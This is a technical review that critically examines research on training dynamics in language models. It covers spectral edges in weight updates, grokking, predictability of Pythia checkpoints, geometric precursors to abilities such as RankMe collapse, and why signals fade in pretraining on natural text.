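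### Spectral edge dynamics

Curvature describes the ground around a checkpoint. A series of weight updates shows where the model actually went. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, looks for a few dominant directions in recent updates:

1. Save the weights at equal intervals and subtract each checkpoint from the next. Xu saved them every 200 steps.

2. Stack the latest $W$ differences as the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column per weight. Xu mostly used $W=10$, which covers 2,000 steps.

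3. Compute the inner product of every pair of rows. This gives a small matrix, $XX^\top$, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $X$.

4. Divide each singular value by the next. The largest ratio marks the "spectral edge".

For singular values 10, 8, 4 and 3.6, the ratios of each value to the next are 1.25, 2 and 1.11. The edge comes after the second value, where the ratio is largest, so two directions dominate the recent movement.

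Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, with four seeds. The edge came after the second singular value. The ratio $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ rose from about 1.2 to a peak of about 1.75, stayed high, and collapsed at around step 7,500, with a spread of only 300 steps between seeds. The validation loss levelled off at the same time or within 200 steps. In two of the four seeds, the average size of the updates correlated with the validation loss more strongly than the ratio did, so the edge isn't clearly better than this simpler measure.

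The signal was much weaker in a single run of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, where the ratio $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ reached only about 1.12. Xu chose this ratio from the nine available because it correlated most strongly with the validation loss (0.87). Choosing it this way makes the correlation hard to interpret, especially as Xu also reports that the largest-ratio rule put the edge after the first or second value in this run.

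At step 17,800 of that run, Xu switched the training text from FineWeb to OpenWebText. Three detection methods applied to the ratio placed the change at step 18,000 or 18,200. This shows that the edge responds to a disruption, but not that it can detect a change of data source in particular, because the learning rate switched from a cosine schedule to a constant at the same point. The disruption was also visible in the validation loss, which dropped from 3.291 to 3.162 by the next checkpoint.

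Whether the edge leads or follows the loss depends on the window length, $W$. In the 51M model, the loss led by one checkpoint with $W=10$, but the edge led by one with $W=20$. The 124M model showed a similar reversal. Xu thinks this happens because longer windows take in more of the training history, but the reason may be simpler. Xu's definition dates a window by its first update. If the plots do the same, a longer window includes more updates from after its date and can appear to lead for that reason alone. For forecasting, dating each window by its last update would avoid this problem.

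For large models, Xu suggests storing a random projection of each difference (about 100 numbers) instead of all the weights. In the 51M model, the projection changed the ratio by 7.4% on average, which is tolerable for a ratio of 1.75 but probably not for 1.12.

### What drives the edge in grokking

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a theoretical paper, treats the edge as a gap between stronger and weaker parts of the signal. Xu had earlier described the edge as the boundary between signal and noise, but the paper drops this account because even the smallest singular values were at least nine times the estimated noise threshold. The position of the edge also depends on the optimizer. On the same TinyStories model, the edge came after the second singular value with AdamW and after the first with Muon.

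The same paper reports that changes in the gap preceded grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. But weight decay also changes the updates directly, by subtracting a small fraction of every weight at each step, so the two groups' spectra would differ even if grokking had no effect on them.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) separated each update into its gradient and weight-decay parts and measured how much each contributed to movement along the leading direction. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 97.6% of this movement on Dyck and 88.7% on SCAN. At grokking, its share dropped to 5.3% on Dyck and 0.2% on SCAN, and weight decay supplied the rest. Xu describes this as a switch from learning to compression. The switch lasted on SCAN, but on Dyck the gradient's share had risen back to 87% late in training.

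After grokking, small movements along the Dyck model's edge hardly changed its predictions. But removing the two leading directions from the attention weights reduced accuracy by 0.58, while removing two random directions had no effect. Xu concludes that the model depends on the edge's orientation but not on the model's position along the edge.

The size of what was removed could also explain the difference. A direction driven mainly by weight decay points largely along the weight vector, so deleting it probably removes much of that vector's length. For the Dyck model's 131,000 attention weights, the component along two random directions would have only about 0.4% of the vector's length. A fairer control would remove a component of equal length.

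Xu also removed weight decay after the Dyck model had grokked. Test accuracy was 0.973, compared with 0.982 when weight decay continued, so keeping the solution no longer required weight decay.

### Updates from published checkpoints

Xu could choose how often to save the weights. Most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints differ by the sum of 1,000 updates. Suppose each update to a weight is a steady drift $\mu$ plus independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ steps,

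$$\text{drift} = n\mu, \qquad \text{noise} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma$$

Over 1,000 steps, the drift grows 1,000-fold and the noise only about 32-fold. A drift one hundredth the size of the noise, invisible in a single update, becomes about a third the size of the noise. Differences between published checkpoints are therefore good for finding slow, steady movement.

Differences between checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart are bad for finding short events. If a weight moves quickly for 50 steps, the difference includes only its net displacement over those steps, added to its movement during the other 950. If the weight moves away and comes back between checkpoints, that movement adds nothing to the difference.

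The spectral edge is especially hard to measure from checkpoints. Ten differences between consecutive Pythia checkpoints cover 10,000 steps, five times as many as Xu's window. The first evenly spaced window starts at step 1,000, too late to capture the formation of induction heads in Howe's runs. Starting earlier would mix long and short intervals, so the singular values would partly reflect checkpoint spacing.

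Wang and Du tried using checkpoint differences in place of gradients. Their method places the entries of a gradient or difference on a random network, then repeatedly passes part of every entry above a threshold to its neighbours until none remain above it. They count how often entries do this and measure the exponent with which the total grows as the number of parameters increases. In their earlier grokking studies, this exponent crossed 1 near the moment of generalization. In pretraining, it stayed close to 1, with no sharp crossing, for both Pico-LM's gradients and Pythia's checkpoint differences. An exponent near 1 is not very surprising, because a tenth of the entries start above the threshold in a model of any size.

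In the Pico gradients, the process lasted longer in larger models, but in the Pythia checkpoint differences, its duration depended only weakly on model size. Randomized data gave nearly the same baseline for both, so the method's calibration doesn't explain the contrast. But Pico and Pythia are also different models, and Wang and Du do not treat gradients and checkpoint differences as interchangeable. Measuring both kinds of data on the same run would be a better test.

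### Predicting the next few checkpoints of Pythia

Wang and colleagues asked how well recent weight changes predict the next ones. They used Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M at 123 anchor checkpoints, from step 7,000 to step 129,000. At each anchor, they compared the five preceding weight changes between checkpoints with the total weight change over the next five checkpoints.

One simple measure is sign agreement, the share of weights whose last change has the same sign as their total change over the next 5,000 steps. A steady drift gives 1 and a random walk gives 0.5. If the weights only jitter around a fixed point, an increase is usually followed by a decrease and vice versa, so the agreement falls below 0.5, to 1/3 for Gaussian jitter.

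In Pythia-70M, the large weight matrices quickly fell below 0.5 and stayed there, which means their weights tended to reverse part of their previous change. Noise in successive differences is therefore not fully independent, and the factor of 32 above is probably too high for these matrices. Biases and normalization weights were consistently more predictable.

Wang and colleagues also divided the matrices into small groups and measured how much of each group's future movement lay outside the directions of its last five changes. This share tends to be low for small groups by chance, because five directions cover much of a low-dimensional space. In the image classifiers they also studied, 31% of groups of 16 weights passed a fixed threshold, but chance accounted for about 25 of those 31 percentage points.

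They therefore built a null distribution by shuffling weights between groups while keeping the group sizes and each weight's own history. The calibrated threshold is the score that only 5% of the shuffled groups exceeded. They did find "predictable pockets", groups that moved much more predictably than the rest. These made up about 6% of the pooled observations, and most did not last.

Where and when pockets of predictability appear depends on how the weights are grouped. In Pythia-70M's attention matrices, predictability for whole heads was concentrated early in training and had largely faded by about step 20,000. For single rows, pockets were rare at first and mostly appeared later, starting in the deeper layers. A researcher who looked only at heads would have concluded that the structure had disappeared.

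In the same matrices, sign agreement turned upward near step 50,000, around the minimum of the training loss, and peaked near step 75,000. Wang and colleagues decline to say that either change caused the other and make no claim about the mechanism. They also call their measures retrospective. A score for step 50,000 requires the weights from step 55,000, so an alarm based on it would come at least 5,000 steps late.

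## Testing whether geometry changes before an ability appears

To call a change in geometry a precursor of an ability, a researcher has to date the two separately and show that the change came first. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tried this on small models trained on arithmetic and string tasks, and then on Pythia. Billa found that hidden states collapse into a few dimensions and recover before a model learns a hard task, in one case about 49,000 steps before. The order seems real, but the collapse comes at about the same early step for every task, so it will precede anything a model learns late.

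### Dating the event

When an ability seems to appear in training depends on the score used to measure it. Suppose an answer has four characters and a model gets each one right with probability $p$. Its exact-match accuracy is about $p^4$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 6% to 66%, while the log-probability per character rises gradually from −0.69 to −0.11. A model needs $p = 0.84$ to reach 50% accuracy on four-character answers and $p = 0.92$ on eight-character ones, so it reaches that threshold later on the longer task even if it learns both equally fast.

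In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear suddenly as language models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring could produce such jumps, which is the core of the "emergence mirage" argument. That debate mostly concerned finished models of different sizes. Billa has since compared log-probability and accuracy within single training runs, and they diverge there too. Accuracy took 3 to 15 times as many steps to pass 50% as log-probability took to pass its midpoint. When log-probability passed its midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. In the smallest model, log-probability on two-digit multiplication passed its midpoint at step 1,500, but accuracy never reached 50% in 100,000 steps.

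The mirage argument is a good warning about scores, but it can't explain every sharp change. The copy advantage that Howe measured in Pythia is a continuous score, yet its entire rise occurred between two neighbouring checkpoints. The argument also doesn't settle which score to use. Accuracy is better for finding when a model can do a task, and log-probability is better for finding when it began to learn.

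Even an absolute threshold, which doesn't depend on the rest of the run, has to be above what guessing achieves. Billa counts a task as acquired at the first step where accuracy is at least 50% and stays there for three checkpoints in a row. That standard is demanding for multiplication but very easy to meet for parity, where the model only has to say whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. A model that always answers "even" scores about 50%, so if the test set contains slightly more even strings than odd ones, the model is counted as having acquired parity.

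This may be why the parity dates are so erratic. Billa's paper has two substantially different versions, and the 25-million-parameter model learned six-bit parity at step 100 in the earlier one and step 2,500 in the current one. The earlier version attributes the irregular results to interactions between task structure and model capacity, but guessing seems a simpler explanation. For a task with two possible answers, a threshold of 75%, halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, would be safer.

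Requiring three checkpoints in a row filters out brief spikes, but how long the ability must last depends on the number of steps between checkpoints. Three consecutive checkpoints from Billa span 200 steps early in training, 1,000 steps after step 10,000 and 4,000 steps after step 50,000.

### Eight tasks in six small models

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, each on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting short sequences, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, multiplication, and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder of a division). Each task had three difficulty levels, giving 144 combinations of task, level and model. The models read single characters, and only the answers counted toward the loss. Most runs have 206 or 256 checkpoints, including one every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps.

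The models acquired 142 of the 144 combinations. The two failures were both on two-digit multiplication, one in the smallest model and one in the largest, whose training was stopped at step 18,000 to save compute. Comparison was the quickest task to learn, taking 100 steps in the largest model, while two-digit multiplication took up to 56,000. Larger models generally learned the slow tasks sooner. For example, the hardest level of modular arithmetic took the smallest model 16,000 steps and the 85-million-parameter model 6,000.

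For each task, Billa measured RankMe (the effective number of dimensions) on the last layer's hidden states for 200 examples. RankMe dropped sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model size, then recovered. The drop was largest in the layers nearest the output.

The minimum, which Billa calls the collapse floor, differed between tasks. For modular arithmetic it was close to 2 at every model size. For addition it averaged 3.9 in the earlier version, and for multiplication 5.3, with higher floors in larger models. Billa suggests that the floor is the smallest number of dimensions the task requires, and that modular arithmetic needs two because its numbers fit on a circle.

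There are reasons to doubt this. The models reached the floor thousands of steps before they could do modular arithmetic at the harder levels, so they hadn't yet found a solution at that point. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies for modular addition, and each frequency needs its own two-dimensional circle, which makes ten dimensions in all. A floor near 2 might instead mean that the model's early guesses hardly depend on the input. The description of the measurement also includes no centring step, so a growing shared offset could account for part of the drop.

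### Precursor rates

Billa calls a measure a precursor for a task if its characteristic change, such as the RankMe minimum, comes before the model learns the task. The precursor rate is the share of cases where this happens. The comparison covers RankMe, the LLC, the largest Hessian eigenvalue and two measures of gradient diversity. Gradient effective rank is the effective number of directions among the gradients of single examples. Gradient covariance rank is the same quantity for batch gradients, but it uses only the first 50,000 parameters. The compute figures are for one checkpoint of the smallest model.

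| Measure | Rate in the earlier version | Rate in the current version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 71% and 75% in the two smallest models, 38% in the others; 100% for hard tasks | 100% for hard tasks | 1 second |
| Gradient effective rank | About 62% | 38% | 85 seconds |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 17%, on the general loss | 100%, on each task's own loss | 1 second per task |
| Gradient covariance rank | About 50% | 100%, measured per task | 6 seconds per task |
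| LLC | None of 24 cases | No discrete precursor | 11 seconds |

Only RankMe covers all the model sizes. Billa describes it as the only reliable precursor because, although the Hessian and gradient covariance measures also reach 100%, their curves are too noisy for monitoring. The current version's text gives RankMe a rate of 100% for hard tasks at every size, but one of its tables gives 89% at two sizes.

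The rates changed a lot between versions. The Hessian went from the second-worst measure to a perfect score after it was computed from each task's own loss instead of the general loss. Task-specific measurement may reveal a signal that the average over tasks had hidden, as Billa believes, or nearly any curve with an early turning point may pass this test.

### Why hard tasks always have a precursor

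Billa sorts tasks into easy and hard by when the models learn them. The easy ones (copying, reversing, comparison, parity and sorting) are typically acquired within the first 2,500 steps, during the collapse or soon after it. Addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication take thousands or tens of thousands of steps. If the collapse ends at step $t_c$ and the model acquires the task at step $t_e$, the lead is

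$$L = t_e - t_c, \qquad t_c \approx 200 \text{ to } 1{,}000$$

Since $t_c$ is nearly the same for every task, the lead is roughly the acquisition time $t_e$ minus a constant. Hard tasks have a large $t_e$ by definition, so their leads are also positive by definition.

A signal can have a high precursor rate without containing any information about the task. For example, the end of learning-rate warmup would get a rate of 100% at the two higher difficulty levels, although it contains no information about addition or multiplication. Warmup ends at step 1,000 in all these runs, and no model in either version acquired a hard task at those levels before step 2,600. The exceptions would be at the lowest level, where two models in the earlier version learned one-digit multiplication by step 700. A similar case could account for the two rates of 89%.

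Billa's robustness checks fit this reading. Raising the accuracy threshold from 50% to 70% increased RankMe's rate across all tasks from 71% to 100% in the smallest model, and from 38% to 62% in the 7-million-parameter model. Billa says the increase is mechanical, because a model reaches a higher threshold later, which gives the collapse and recovery more time to finish first.

The absence of a lead on easy tasks is just as uninformative. In some models, fewer than three RankMe measurements came before an easy task was acquired, and the earlier version states that this makes a precursor impossible to detect. Leads do depend on a task's difficulty relative to the model's capacity, since larger models learn the same task sooner and its lead shrinks. But a lead that depends on difficulty only through when the task is acquired can't be used to predict when that will happen.

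The choice of score makes this worse. Log-probability improves before accuracy does, which leaves less room for geometry to lead it. The earlier version argues the opposite, that its leads are conservative because geometry would lead log-probability by even more. In the 85-million-parameter model, accuracy passed 50% on the middle level of addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication at steps 2,600, 3,200 and 4,100. Dividing these steps by the earlier version's typical ratio for each task puts the log-probability midpoints between about steps 300 and 1,100, mostly inside the collapse. These estimates are rough because the ratios are averages. Still, much of the lead on hard tasks seems to come from scoring them by exact match.

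A precursor would be more convincing if its size or timing distinguished between tasks. In the earlier version, Billa checks this by testing whether RankMe at the floor predicts which of two tasks a model learns first. The prediction was right for 65 of 70 pairs in which one task was easy and the other hard. It was right for 9 of 13 pairs of hard tasks and 23 of 44 pairs of easy ones, which is close to chance. For pairs whose order reverses between model sizes, it predicted the direction correctly in only 9 of 35 cases, significantly worse than chance. Billa concludes that the floor gives little information beyond whether a task is easy or hard, which is already clear from the task definitions.

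The recovery might be a better predictor, since it differs between tasks. RankMe climbs to between 8 and 12 before the model learns addition, and above 15 before it learns multiplication. But RankMe has more time to recover when a task is learned later, and Billa finds a correlation of 0.74 between the amount of recovery and the time of learning. The speed of recovery didn't predict the order in which a model learned the tasks.

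### Freezing layers during the collapse

The earlier version also describes an experiment in which Billa froze part of a model for the first 1,000 steps to test whether the collapse near the output matters for learning. In the two-layer model, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition from step 19,500 to step 33,500, and freezing the input layer brought it forward to step 11,500. Both results are what one would expect if the output layer has to reorganize first.

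Other tasks did not follow the pattern. Freezing either layer delayed modular arithmetic. The ordinary model never learned two-digit multiplication, but the model with a frozen output layer learned it at step 84,000. In a six-layer model, freezing either the first or the last layer sped up learning on all three hard tasks. Billa calls the evidence suggestive in the small model and inconclusive in the larger one. Freezing the output layer of a two-layer model also freezes half of its layers, so the delay may have little to do with the collapse.

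### What linear probes found before acquisition

Billa also tested whether the hidden states contain the answer before the model can give it. At each checkpoint, Billa trained a logistic regression (a linear probe) to predict the correct next character from the last layer's hidden states. The probes often succeeded at checkpoints where the model still failed the task, which Billa takes as evidence of hidden learning.

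The comparison is uneven because the probe gets credit for each correct character, while the model has to get the whole answer right. In the smallest model, probe accuracy on multiplication rose from 0.39 at initialization to 0.59 just before acquisition. If each character of a four-digit product were right with probability 0.59, independently of the others, the whole product would be right only 12% of the time. Probe accuracy can therefore exceed the model's accuracy even when the probe detects only information that the model uses.

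Parity is a more extreme case, where probes on random, untrained networks scored between 0.87 and 0.92. Most of that score probably reflects spelling. "ODD" and "EVEN" have seven letters between them, so a probe that guessed the first letter at random and got the rest right would score about 6/7, or 0.86.

The increase in probe accuracy during training is more informative than its level, and it varies by task. Before acquisition, probe accuracy on addition rose by 0.09 to 0.18 across the five model sizes in the earlier version. On modular arithmetic, the task with the most stable floor, it rose by at most 0.06, and in two of the five models it did not rise. So there is some evidence of learning before acquisition for addition and multiplication, but very little for modular arithmetic.

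### Could the LLC have shown a transition?

Billa estimated the LLC only on the smallest model. In the earlier version, it changed at the same time as behaviour in 23 of 24 combinations of task and level, and after it in the remaining one. That version contrasts this result with Hoogland and colleagues' findings, but the current one says they agree. The current reading is fairer because Hoogland and colleagues matched LLC stages to changes in behaviour and structure, which doesn't require the LLC to change first. The same is true of Wang's *Loss Landscape Geometry Reveals Stagewise Development of Transformers*, which also connects stages to such changes.

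The sampler's settings limit what can be concluded from the missing lead. Billa used a localization strength $\gamma$ of 10,000, a hundred times the value that Hoogland and colleagues give in the text of their paper. By itself, the localization term lets each weight vary around its checkpoint value with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. Billa set the inverse temperature $\beta$ to 1.0 but does not state whether the sampler also multiplies it by the number of examples, $n$, which would change what the estimate measures.

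If there is no multiplication, $n\beta$ is 1. With localization this strong, a direction with a curvature of 100 would contribute only 1% of the 1/2 it should. The loss would have little effect on the sampler, and the estimate would be close to the average rise in loss when every weight receives random noise of size 0.01. That noise is large enough to matter, since GPT-2's initial weights have a standard deviation of only 0.02.

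Such an estimate could change during training, but perhaps only together with behaviour. If the noise is strong enough to destroy a newly learned ability and push the loss on that task back to the level of guessing, the estimate is the guessing loss minus the current loss. It then rises exactly when the model improves, regardless of how the true LLC changes.

If the sampler does multiply by $n$, and $n$ is the 200 diagnostic examples, the estimate could detect changes in steep directions but would still miss most changes in shallow ones. A direction would contribute half of what it should at a curvature of 50, compared with a curvature of 4.6 under the settings of Hoogland and colleagues.

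The LLC values might show which convention applies. With $n\beta = 1$, the estimate is a difference in loss, so it should normally be no more than a few units, even though the theoretical maximum for this model is about 200,000. Billa repeated the estimate five times at each of three checkpoints and found variation below 5%, but this shows only that the sampler is consistent. A sweep over $\gamma$ would be more useful. Until someone runs one, this null result is weak evidence about whether the LLC can change before an ability appears.

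### Two accounts of Pythia

Billa then measured RankMe in Pythia on seven diagnostic sets, including subject-verb agreement, word analogies, arithmetic, factual recall and simple deduction. In the 160M and 410M models, RankMe fell by 50 to 90% within the first 32 to 256 steps on every set, then partly recovered. Both versions report this collapse but differ on what it implies about abilities.

The earlier version reports a negative result. RankMe lagged behind behaviour in the 160M model, and the 410M results were mixed. The 2.8B analysis had only 17 checkpoints, between steps 50,000 and 80,000. Arithmetic improved markedly at about step 65,000, but RankMe on arithmetic prompts continued a slow decline that also appeared on several other prompt sets. Billa attributed the failure to Pythia's training data, which was mixed text with no boundaries between tasks, whereas the small models had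 trained on the same kind of input as the diagnostic sets.

The current version follows the 2.8B model through all of training, with 72 checkpoints, and adds a logical deduction task that is hard for the model. On this task, RankMe changed about 49,000 steps before the ability appeared, while on the easy benchmarks it showed no lead. The paper therefore now argues that a precursor appears when a task is hard for the model, and no longer treats the lack of task boundaries as the obstacle.

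One task in one training run is weak evidence for such a large change in the explanation, and the arithmetic result fits the new explanation poorly. Arithmetic improved markedly at step 65,000, so it wasn't easy in the sense of being learned during the collapse, and it should have had its own signal. The older explanation could still be right about task-specific signals, and the lead on logical deduction could have the same numerical cause as in the small models.

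The current version also proposes using a small model as a guide to a large one, because RankMe in Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B correlates above 0.92 at 71 of the 72 checkpoints. A correlation that holds at almost every checkpoint may mostly reflect differences between the prompt sets, since both models read the same prompts and some sets are more varied than others. For example, the set for in-context learning has only 16 prompts, which caps its RankMe at 16 in any model. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the small model can predict when the large one will learn something.

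### The lead of 49,000 steps

Billa reports a lead of 49,000 steps but does not state the steps at which it starts and ends. A recovery at about step 1,000 and an event at step 50,000 would fit, but accuracy was only 24% at step 50,000, compared with 50% at the end of training (step 143,000).

For Pythia, Billa dates abilities by log-probability because some of the benchmarks have no clear accuracy score. But Billa rejects this criterion for the small models, because a model at the log-probability midpoint usually can't do the task yet. If an ability is instead dated by when the model reaches 50% accuracy, it appears at or near the end of training, and the geometry's lead grows to about 140,000 steps even though the geometric measurements are the same.

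The number of questions also matters, but the paper doesn't give it for this task. The deduction set among the seven benchmarks has 26 questions. An accuracy of 24% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 26 questions and under 3 with 250. If each question has four options, 24% is no better than guessing.

Pythia-410M provides the most direct evidence against using the collapse to predict that an ability will appear. Its RankMe on the deduction task collapses, but the model never acquires the ability in a lasting way. The 2.8B model's RankMe also collapses, and that model does learn deduction, but only much later. The smallest of Billa's own models is a similar but less clear case, because its RankMe on multiplication collapsed and it learned the easier levels but never the two-digit one.

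A fairer test would fix a rule for dating each task's recovery before looking at the accuracy curves, then check whether tasks that recover later are also learned later. The comparison would have to stay within one model and one difficulty class, where the floor and the speed of recovery have already performed poorly. A useful control would be to train a small model on the same mixture, but with random answers for one task. The model can't learn that task, so if RankMe on the task still collapses and recovers at the usual steps, the pattern doesn't depend on acquiring the ability.

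## Why a clear signal fades in pretraining on natural text

In pretraining, a model learns many things from text in which each one matters only occasionally, whereas the data for a controlled task contain little besides the few things the model learns. As a result, a flat curve in pretraining can mean either that the measure missed a real event or that no sharp event took place.

### Dilution

An ability that lowers the loss by $\delta$ on a fraction $f$ of tokens lowers the mean by $f\delta$, or 0.002 nats for a drop of 2 nats on 0.1% of tokens. If losses vary between tokens with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean over $N$ tokens has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so the drop equals three standard errors when

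$$N = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{f\delta}\right)^2$$

Assuming a spread of 3 nats, $N$ is about 20 million tokens. If we measure only the affected tokens, $f$ is 1 and about 20 tokens are enough, but finding them still requires reading about 20,000 tokens of ordinary text.

The number of tokens needed may be lower, because researchers usually test every checkpoint on the same text, so only the spread of the per-token changes in loss matters. If that spread is 0.5 nats, about 560,000 tokens are enough. But testing on more text doesn't separate the effect of the ability from the effects of everything else the model is learning. If the mean loss falls by 0.02 nats between two checkpoints, the ability still accounts for only a tenth of that drop.

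Dilution also weakens geometric measures that use the mean loss. Suppose the loss on the affected tokens has a curvature of 100 along some direction in weight space, and the loss on all other tokens doesn't depend on that direction. Averaging over all tokens reduces the curvature to 0.1. With the language-model settings of Hoogland and colleagues, the LLC estimate would then include about 2% of that direction's contribution instead of 96%.

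Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured Pythia's loss on about 10 million individual tokens in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the mean loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). The mean therefore hardly changes when the model improves on tokens it already predicts fairly well.

One way to test whether dilution hides the signal is to measure only inputs that need the ability. If the signal is still missing, dilution isn't the reason, or not the only one. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde et al., 2026) comes close to this test. It trained small models on web text and tested them on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. It subtracted the hidden state of the ungrammatical sentence from that of the grammatical one, which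 removes much of the information unrelated to grammar, and computed the effective rank of the differences (the same formula as RankMe). The rank fluctuated while the models were learning to generalize and settled at a higher level only afterward, so isolating the ability did not produce a sharp marker.

### Overlap

Many abrupt changes at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues made this idea precise in their quantization model, which assumes that language modelling consists of separate skills, or quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. The share of tokens that need the $k$-th quantum follows a power law,

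$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. If rarer quanta take proportionally longer to learn, the $k$-th arrives at step $T k^{\alpha+1}$, where $T$ is the time for the first. Adding up the shares of the quanta still missing after $n$ of them gives a loss that approaches its floor roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, a smooth power law.

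For a worked example, take $\alpha = 0.083$, which Michaud and colleagues estimated from how Pythia's loss falls with model size. Assume that each quantum lowers the loss on its own tokens by 2 nats in a single step and that the first quantum takes 100 steps to learn.

| Quantum | Learned at about step | Share of tokens | Drop in mean loss (nats) | Mean loss still above the floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
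| 1st | 100 | 7.9% | 0.16 | 1.84 |
| 10th | 1,200 | 0.65% | 0.013 | 1.57 |
| 100th | 15,000 | 0.054% | 0.0011 | 1.30 |
| 500th | 84,000 | 0.0095% | 0.0002 | 1.14 |

The first few drops in mean loss would be visible. Around step 15,000, however, about six quanta arrive between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints, and each lowers the mean loss by only about 0.001 nats. The loss would therefore appear to fall steadily, even though the model learned each skill in one jump.

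Michaud and colleagues trained a network on a synthetic dataset of 500 parity tasks, each of which asks whether a particular set of three bits has an odd sum. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) repeated this with 64 parity tasks and found that the drop in the combined loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on a typical task.

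The evidence from natural text is weaker. When Michaud and colleagues compared finished Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several. They call the second kind polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients to test whether group sizes followed the predicted power law. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the predicted exponent was −1.08. The difference is within the uncertainty, but it corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.24 instead of 0.08, so the test was unlikely to fail even if the prediction was wrong.

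Polygenic tokens also make the theory hard to refute, because a token that depends on enough small jumps looks just like one that the language model learns gradually. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. But the theory makes one testable prediction, that tokens sharing a skill should improve at the same step. If closely spaced checkpoints from a single run show no such groups, overlapping jumps probably don't explain the smooth curve.

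A later paper, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), keeps the idea of discrete skills but changes how fast models learn them. It finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps, and compares it with a "Domino model", in which skills arrive one after another at a steady rate. With $\alpha = 0.083$, however, the two models predict exponents of 0.077 and 0.083, which would be hard to tell apart on a real loss curve.

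Minniti and colleagues theorize that the time a model takes to learn a skill depends on how hard the skill is given what the model already knows, as well as on how common it is. In their experiments, changing how often the data required a composite skill and its simpler component could reverse the order in which the network learned them. An order found with one corpus may therefore not hold for another. They have not tested the theory on natural language.

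Separating the loss by token may not be enough either. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) trained a model to add three-digit numbers. The loss curves for the digits of the answer were easy to tell apart, but the skill of carrying a 1 had no loss curve of its own. The next section explains how they found that skill.

### Diagnostic inputs unlike the training text

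In most controlled tasks, the diagnostic inputs come from the same generator as the training data. For a pretrained model, researchers write prompts or use an existing benchmark, and that format may be rare in the training data. Billa at first gave a similar explanation for the missing precursors in Pythia.

The grammar experiment shows how much the choice of test examples can change when an ability seems to appear. For each sentence pair, Muckatira and colleagues extracted the phrase that contains the contrast, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", and searched the training text for it. Pairs with a match formed the exposed group. Models with 60 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on the exposed group before the unexposed group for five of six grammatical patterns, usually 100 to 900 steps earlier. The runs lasted 2,000 steps, so a researcher who tested only unexposed phrases could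 date the ability almost half a run too late.

Random splits of the same sizes rarely produced such long lags, so group size doesn't explain them. Exposure may not explain them either. A phrase counts as exposed if it occurs anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even after the model has passed 80%. Phrases that occur in the training text also tend to contain common words, which models learn early, and a random split doesn't control for that. Whatever the cause, the model acquires the same ability at different times for the two groups of phrases.

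Unfamiliar inputs don't always prevent a change from being detected. Howe's copying test uses repeated sequences of random tokens, which hardly resemble natural text, yet it shows one of the sharpest changes in Pythia. Copying works on any tokens, though, and narrower abilities may transfer less well. Diagnostic inputs taken from the training corpus would show whether unfamiliarity is the cause in a given case. If the ability appears on those inputs and the geometry still doesn't change, unfamiliar inputs can't explain the missing signal.

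### Text seen only once

Grokking involves a long plateau between fitting the training data and generalizing. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) describes a network that learns to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. The network fitted its training set by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only around epoch 9,600, after some 9,000 more passes over the same examples. From about epoch 5,000, while test accuracy was still at chance, a brief increase in weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner, and larger increases had larger effects. Earlier increases had no consistent effect. The network was therefore changing during the plateau, and a model without a plateau has no such period to study.

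*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) explains the delay with a model simple enough to solve. Each input has one weak feature that determines the label and $d$ random features unrelated to it. With $n$ training examples, the random features account for about $d/n$ of the variation in the labels by chance. In one experiment, with 360 random features and 400 examples, they account for about 90%. The model fits this chance variation quickly and learns the useful feature slowly. With 40,000 examples, the random features would account for less than 1%, and the model would gain almost nothing from memorizing.

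Pretraining on fresh text resembles the case with many examples. If a model sees each batch only once, its loss on that batch before the update is already a loss on unseen text, so the training and test curves should not separate. Even with a fixed training set, the delay in grokking does not appear reliably. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. In its experiments with the primes 193, 197 and 199, no sampled model size showed a delay in all ten seeds.

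A single pass through the text removes only the delay and any signal that depends on it. It doesn't prevent sharp events in general, since induction heads form abruptly in models that see most of their text once.

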